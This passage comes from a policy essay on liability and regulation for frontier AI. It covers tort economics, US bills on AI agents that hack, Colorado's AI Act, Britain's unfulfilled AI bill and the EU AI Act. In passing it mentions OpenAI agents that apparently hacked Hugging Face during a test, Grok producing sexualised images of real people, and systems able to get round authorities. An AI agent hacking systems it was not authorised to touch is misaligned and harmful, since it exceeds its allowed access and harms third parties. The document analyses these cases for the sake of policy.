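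Suppose a safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve the risk. It would be worth buying because it would save the public an expected $500 million, but it would save the developer only $50 million, so a company that cared only about its legal bills would not buy it. Doubts about causation widen the gap. If they left victims with only a one-in-three chance of winning, the safeguard would save the developer about $17 million.

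In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

| Shavell's condition | What it favours | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the risk** | Liability if companies know more than officials about the danger and the cost of reducing it | Developers know their models best, though OpenAI missed the July attack for about a week |
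| **Ability to pay** | Regulation if the harm could exceed a company's assets | A catastrophe would exceed them |
| **Chance of escaping suit** | Regulation if victims are scattered, or the harm is slow to appear or hard to trace | Likely for most diffuse or invisible harms |
| **Administrative cost** | Usually liability, because courts spend money only after harm occurs | A small advantage, since few companies meet the legal thresholds |

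Shavell thought that most serious risks call for both liability and regulation. For frontier AI, his conditions for choosing between them suggest leaving ordinary harms largely to the courts, since victims can find the developer and the developer can pay. They favour regulation for catastrophes and for harms that people can't see. The best argument for caution about such regulation comes from his first condition, whether the regulator knows more about the risk than the developer, because a government with few experts may require the wrong precautions.

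### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil tried to adapt liability to catastrophes as well. He proposed strict liability for the dangers that advanced AI systems create. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller incident shows that a developer was running a risk too large to insure. Developers would then pay for a possible catastrophe before it happened, while they still existed and had the money.

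In the example above, the developer's expected bill falls $900 million a year short of the expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1-in-50 chance each year of causing a minor incident. A punitive award of $45 billion for each minor incident would make up the difference, since a fiftieth of $45 billion is $900 million. A company worth $100 billion could pay that. If minor incidents had only a 1-in-200 chance, the award would have to be $180 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay in full. The proposal therefore works only for catastrophes that are usually preceded by minor incidents.

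Even then, the Constitution is an obstacle. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the minor incident caused $10 million in damage, $45 billion would be 4,500 times the compensation. The court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the likely harm rather than the actual harm, which supports Weil's argument. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not in the case, and nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside the case.

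The award would also depend on the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe, about which experts disagree widely. In this example, a jury that put the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the award from $45 billion to $4.5 billion. Weil's supporters can answer that regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide how strict to be, and that a rough price for risk is better than a price of zero. A harder objection is that a company facing a $45 billion award for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, so the law would need severe penalties for failing to report incidents.

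The plan also depends on someone bringing the case. Hugging Face, the victim of the most obvious recent near miss, chose to cooperate with OpenAI. The prospect of billions of dollars might persuade a victim to sue, or at least raise the price of a private settlement.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay billions would want to inspect the model and would charge less for safer practices, so the developer would pay for its risks before anything went wrong. But insurers have little data on AI catastrophes, and none could pay out $1 trillion. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* a discussion in Washington of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. Under that law, nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a cap of roughly $16 billion. Victims would depend on Congress for any damages above the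 cap. A similar cap for AI would leave the public to bear most of the cost of the largest risks, which are the reason for the scheme.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits over harm by AI agents with two alternatives. Governments could give developers immunity in return for audits and disclosure, or a fund could compensate victims regardless of fault. The fund would help people who can't prove carelessness, but someone would still have to establish that AI had harmed them. Immunity would weaken developers' incentive to take precautions that auditors don't check.

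### Two bills that would create rights to sue

The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. But it generally applies only to people who meant to break in, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack anyone. Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would extend liability to reckless operators and to developers without reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk reports that a developer would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know its agent could hack.

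Krishnan describes Hawley as calling for strict liability, but this text is closer to negligence because it would give a defence to developers with reasonable safeguards. Hawley had earlier backed a broader approach in the AI LEAD Act of 2025. According to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's site, the act would let individuals and attorneys general sue over AI systems with defective designs or inadequate warnings, much as they can sue over other products.

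Lori Trahan released the House proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, as a discussion draft on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Hugging Face was a third party because it had no contract with OpenAI covering the test. Crowell & Moring treat the two bills as similar because both would create a right to sue over hacking.

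These bills would mostly help plaintiffs establish duty and intent. Someone would still need to discover the hack, trace it to an agent and be willing to sue. Neither right to sue would cover a catastrophe that had not happened, or damages beyond what a company could pay. For harms without a victim willing to sue, the most useful provision may be the one in the Senate bill that lets federal and state attorneys general seek orders against attempted as well as completed hacks. Officials could act on a near miss without waiting for the target to complain.

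### Colorado's AI Act

Opponents of AI rules can also use the courts, and they can get a case heard more easily. A company that has to spend money to comply with a law has a concrete injury, so it rarely has trouble establishing standing.

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, dealt with algorithmic discrimination, a harm its victims seldom see. Suppose an automated hiring tool rejects 50% of younger applicants and 60% of equally qualified older ones. A rejected older applicant can't tell whether age was a factor. Of every 60 older applicants rejected, 50 would have been rejected at the younger group's rate, so the chance that any one of them was rejected because of bias is one in six. Someone would need data on all the applicants to see the pattern.

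The Act would have made companies look for such patterns. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those businesses would also have had to assess their systems every year, tell people when AI was involved, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal. Only the state attorney general could have enforced these duties.

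Existing discrimination law can address some of these harms. Dickinson Wright cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed on the theory that a vendor of hiring software can be liable as the employers' agent. The applicant, Derek Mobley, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies using the same software, which led him to suspect a pattern, but someone with three rejections would have had much less evidence of one.

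Colorado's law never took effect in its original form. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025 and, in a special session that August, postponed the start to 30 June 2026. That December, President Trump singled out the law in an executive order on state AI laws, saying that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. xAI and the Justice Department then sued over the Colorado law.

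On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice. Broadband Breakfast quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The rejected applicant would learn from the notice that software was involved, but not that it rejects more older people, which she would need to know before she had any reason to sue.

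No one can say how much the lawsuits contributed, since the governor had wanted changes from the start and the June deadline would have forced a decision that spring anyway. But the suits gave legislators who disliked the Act another reason to weaken it, and xAI and the Justice Department did not have to win any argument in court. Like a settlement, replacing the Act left the legal questions unresolved for the next state that tries something similar.

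### Federal challenges and the frontier laws

The executive order called for an AI Litigation Task Force to bring such cases, but the task force's pre-emption argument has a clear constitutional problem because Congress has passed no general AI law for state laws to conflict with. States have also resisted. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order's attempt to withhold broadband money.

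The Federal Trade Commission's draft policy statement offers a way around the lack of a statute. The commission voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to put it out for comment. In the draft, the commission makes the argument that the executive order had asked it to develop: a state forces a company to deceive if it makes the company alter an AI system's truthful output, and federal law already forbids deception. The draft uses Colorado's Act as an example, though Colorado had replaced the Act nearly seven weeks before the vote. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. Judges would not have to defer to the commission's reading, and at the end of November Broadband Breakfast still treated a court ruling on either the task force's claims or the commission's theory as yet to come.

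None of the three frontier laws appears to have faced a court challenge by 4 December. Only SB 53 is in force, and several of the companies it covers supported it or already did what it requires. It does not tell them to alter a model's output, so the commission's argument hardly applies. The nearest case is xAI's suit against California, brought at the end of 2025 over AB 2013, the law on summaries of training data. xAI argued that the law would expose its trade secrets and compel it to speak.

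A challenge to a frontier AI law would probably make a free-speech argument like the one the social media company X made against a California law requiring platforms to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A federal appeals court sided with X in 2024. A developer could argue that a required safety framework likewise forces it to give its views on a disputed subject. California could answer that a framework describes how a company tests its own product, which is closer to a safety data sheet than to an opinion. The claim that one state is regulating the whole country looks weaker, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. New York's rules start in January and Illinois's audits start a year later, and a developer challenging either can cite its compliance costs as an injury.

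## Britain's promised AI bill and the European Union's AI Act

In the United States, a committee chair, 41 senators or the president can block a law on frontier AI. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces no comparable obstacle, but Britain has no such law either. The European Union has one, even though its laws need the approval of a directly elected parliament and most of the 27 national governments.

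### Labour's promise

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons. Ministers control most of the Commons' timetable, a simple majority can end a debate, and the House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year. By convention, the Lords do not reject a bill that carries out a manifesto promise.

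The King's Speech that month, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, was vaguer. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but they listed no AI bill. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article from spring 2026, reports that a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 never appeared, and neither did a consultation that ministers had announced plans for in late 2025. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness expected the bill to be very narrow because the government had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

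Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings. In August, Narayan said that Britain could legislate if voluntary arrangements with developers stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But the government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill.

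A week later, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers called for an AI bill. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a single AI regulator, duties for everyone in the supply chain, and prior approval for some high-risk systems. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Many of these harms are already happening, but victims often do not know that AI was involved. The committee also wanted to prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

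The committee's chair, Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced his own bill in September, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get round the authorities. A developer might not know whether a system met that definition until it was built, so the bill would also restrict "precursors". Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one had no government backing, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out. Scott Wiener, who was similarly persistent, could get a bill to the governor's desk despite the governor's doubts, but a British backbencher usually needs the government to provide parliamentary time.

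Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, which would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from bad actors. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles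 should come first. He hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027, more than three years after the manifesto. Unlike a British law, a G20 agreement would need the consent of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

### British opinion

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people across the UK in late 2024. Respondents saw a list of things that might make them more comfortable with AI, and 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier. Nearly nine in ten said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Like the Fox News question, neither question involved a trade-off, and the first was about comfort with AI in general, not frontier models.

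The closest British equivalent to Gallup's open question is the Ipsos Issues Index. Each month, Ipsos asks about 1,000 adults to name the most important issue facing the country and then any other important issues, without showing them a list. Immigration, the economy and the National Health Service dominated the answers in 2025, and AI was not among the ten issues mentioned most often. As in the United States, the public broadly supported rules for AI but showed little sign of raising the subject themselves.

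Those figures predate the summer of 2026. Burnham told MPs that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI's salience had grown since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He may be right about the public, but a prime minister hears mostly from officials, MPs and company leaders, whose interest can grow faster than the public's. The American polls barely moved while Congress was becoming more interested in AI.

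Ministers have so far broken the promise with little political damage, as one would expect from Converse's account of weak attitudes. Labour had many troubles before Burnham took over, but there is no sign that the missing bill was one of them.

### Four explanations for the delay

Many observers blame Washington for the delay to Britain's AI bill. American pressure probably explains part of the delay, but not why it began. In *AI Report Card Update!*, Davé (2026) suspects a "Washington effect", in which American hostility to AI rules discourages other governments from making them. A British law would mainly bind American companies, and Britain had a trade relationship to protect. But the draft was already due before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Burnham has also become more willing to contradict Trump in public, but no more willing to introduce a bill.

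The government's growth policy fits the record better. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain did not "stymie business with unnecessary red tape" (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*). In a later speech, she said the government aimed to make Britain the fastest country in the G7 to adopt AI (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). She also announced that the Regulating for Growth Bill would provide for an AI Growth Lab, where companies can try out products that existing rules hold back. The Computer Weekly article had listed both frontier AI and the Growth Lab among the subjects that ministers said needed legislation. The government therefore had parliamentary time for AI and used it for a bill that would loosen rules.

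The government could reply that AI adoption helps millions of people now, while the benefit of a frontier law is uncertain. But a law limited to a handful of developers would hardly burden a hospital or small firm that uses their products. It would be more likely to slow growth by leading those developers to invest elsewhere, which also worries governors in the United States.

Copyright made any AI bill riskier for ministers. In 2025, peers used a data bill to demand protection for artists and publishers whose work developers copy for training, and the two Houses sent the bill back and forth for weeks. An AI bill would give peers another chance to make that demand. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* confirms that the government no longer prefers a broad exception that would let developers train on copyrighted work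 unless the owner opted out. The government has not decided what to do instead, so an AI bill still carries that risk.

Narayan has also argued that copyright law makes a frontier law unnecessary. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports him as saying that existing copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train on licensed material, and a developer that copies material without a licence risks a civil suit from the copyright owners. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law therefore does little about the models most Britons use, which companies train abroad,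 and it applies equally to safe and dangerous models.

Low voter pressure made it easier for ministers to delay the bill for the other reasons. It cannot explain why they preferred one AI measure to another, since voters were not demanding a Growth Lab either. But if many people had been ready to change their vote over frontier AI, ministers would have found it harder to put off a manifesto promise for more than two years.

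Relying on existing regulators makes sense for problems such as a biased hiring tool or a misuse of personal data. The case is weaker for frontier models, because the human rights committee found that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release. The government's reply to the committee, published on 20 November, emphasised the role of existing regulators. In a Lords debate reported by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator and supported common principles that each regulator would apply alongside its duties on growth and innovation. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and some told the committee that a lack of money was a bigger problem than a lack of legal powers (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*).

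In late November, a cyberattack forced some services of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said that AI tools had helped the attackers. Ministers responded by turning to an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. They were already considering whether it could also cover AI incidents and near misses. Polo warned that such a duty might fall only on the organisations that AI agents attack. In that case, Hugging Face would have had to report the breach of its systems, but OpenAI would not have had to report anything.

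### The AI Security Institute without a statute

Britain's main source of expertise on frontier models is the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023. It can test the models that developers share with it, publish its findings and advise ministers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give it early access to models. Narayan said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the institute's own, which implies a British budget of about $80 million.

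But the institute has no statutory powers, so it cannot fine a developer or delay a release if the developer declines to share a model, hides an incident or ignores a warning. In 2024, a Commons committee worried that this lack of powers might already be making it harder to get models before release, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. ITPro wrote in October 2026 that the institute had "once again" received early access to major American models, which could mean that access had lapsed or that a new round of testing had begun.

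Under voluntary access, developers may show trusted testers more than a law would require, while a company compelled to share a model may do the minimum. The institute's advice also has influence, since Burnham based his November warning on a letter from it. But voluntary access depends most on a developer's cooperation when the developer has something to hide.

| | AI Security Institute | European Commission's AI Office | California under SB 53 |
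|---|---|---|---|
| **Examine a model** | If the developer agrees | Can require access to models on the EU market | No, but receives summaries of risks from internal use |
| **Require incident reports** | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes |
| **Restrict or withdraw a model** | No | Yes | No |
| **Maximum fine** | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

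### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing EU legislation, and members of the European Parliament cannot introduce bills. Once the Commission has proposed a bill, Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, both assign people to work on it. To approve a proposal, the Council normally needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Unlike a bill in Congress, a proposal can remain under consideration after an election.

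The European Commission's monopoly on proposing EU laws lets a bill advance with little public interest. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, while seeking the European Parliament's approval as Commission president, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The monopoly also lets the Commission abandon a law that others want. In 2025 it withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

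The 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices and imposed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. It had no special rules for general-purpose systems, which can do many things. In November 2021, the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council's work, suggested leaving these systems largely outside the high-risk rules. The French government, which chaired next, proposed in May 2022 to bring some of them in. The Council's agreed position applied certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, but left the details for later.

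The Council adopted that position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its negotiators had worked on it over the previous year, so ChatGPT's release cannot be the reason general-purpose AI entered the bill.

ChatGPT changed what the European Parliament asked for in the AI Act. In June 2023, members voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text with separate duties for "foundation models". Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks, document their models and, for models that generate content, summarise the copyrighted material used in training. The Commission's 2021 proposal had included none of these duties for general-purpose models.

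Both sides had been lobbying well before the public noticed. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems in the AI Act. In 2022, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, as Time magazine later reported. Google and Microsoft also argued that the burden should fall on companies that use general-purpose systems for risky purposes, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

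The most serious challenge to the EU's AI Act came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models. France wanted to protect Mistral and Germany wanted to protect Aleph Alpha, two young companies hoping to compete with American firms. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, more than the 35% needed to block a law, but blocking one also requires at least four governments. In December, negotiators settled on lighter duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. All 27 governments later approved the text.

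This history only partly fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. Developers failed to keep general-purpose systems out of the Council's text when few people were watching, and Parliament's demands grew once many people were paying attention. But the best-organised resistance, from governments as well as companies, came when public attention was at its height.

### Enforcement since August 2026

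Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply.

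The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Through its AI Office, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information, and can fine one that refuses or gives false answers. It can also examine a model and its source code directly, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

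A binding request for information is the least intrusive of these tools and the natural first step. It lets officials obtain information that American plaintiffs have to seek through discovery, without anyone having to be harmed first. Moving from a request to a fine can take years. Under the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. Four months is therefore too short a time to judge the AI Office by its penalties.

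### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The EU postponed the older part of its law, the rules for high-risk systems, when its powers over general-purpose models were about to begin. The Commission proposed the delay in a "digital omnibus" in November 2025, arguing that companies could not comply because the technical standards were late. More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause that summer. National Law Review reports that the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

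The new law delays the rules for uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Applicants whom a biased tool rejects during the delay will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable.

Resistance to the postponement came mostly from organisations. More than 120 civil society groups signed a letter against the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules. They gained some changes in the negotiations but did not get the original dates restored. There was no sign of a wider public revolt, which is unsurprising because the people who lost protection could not tell that they were affected.

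The same omnibus added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators took this up after xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children in early 2026. They acted within months for victims who could see what had happened to them, while the same law postponed protection for people who could not. This is some of the clearest evidence outside the United States for the missing-victims explanation, though the ban was also much easier to write and costs most companies nothing.

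### Institutions, timing and market size

Britain lacks the veto points of the American system but has not passed a frontier AI law, so their absence is not enough to produce one. The EU's AI Act shows that a law can pass despite many veto points and without voters demanding it, if officials have already started work and each institution has to deal with the result. Kingdon's account explains both cases fairly well. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU had a bill that members could amend, while Britain had neither a bill nor a government that wanted one. Labour promised a bill 19 months later, but no draft followed.

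The comparison cannot show that the Commission's monopoly on proposing laws explains the different outcomes, because the EU also started earlier and has a larger market. It proposed the AI Act when ministers in many countries still saw AI rules as a way to lead, whereas Britain made its promise a few months before Trump's re-election. If the Commission had first taken up frontier models in 2025, the year it withdrew the liability directive and proposed the omnibus, it might well have proposed nothing. The EU also offers developers a market of about 450 million people, against Britain's 69 million, so they would lose more money by carrying out a threat to withhold a product there.
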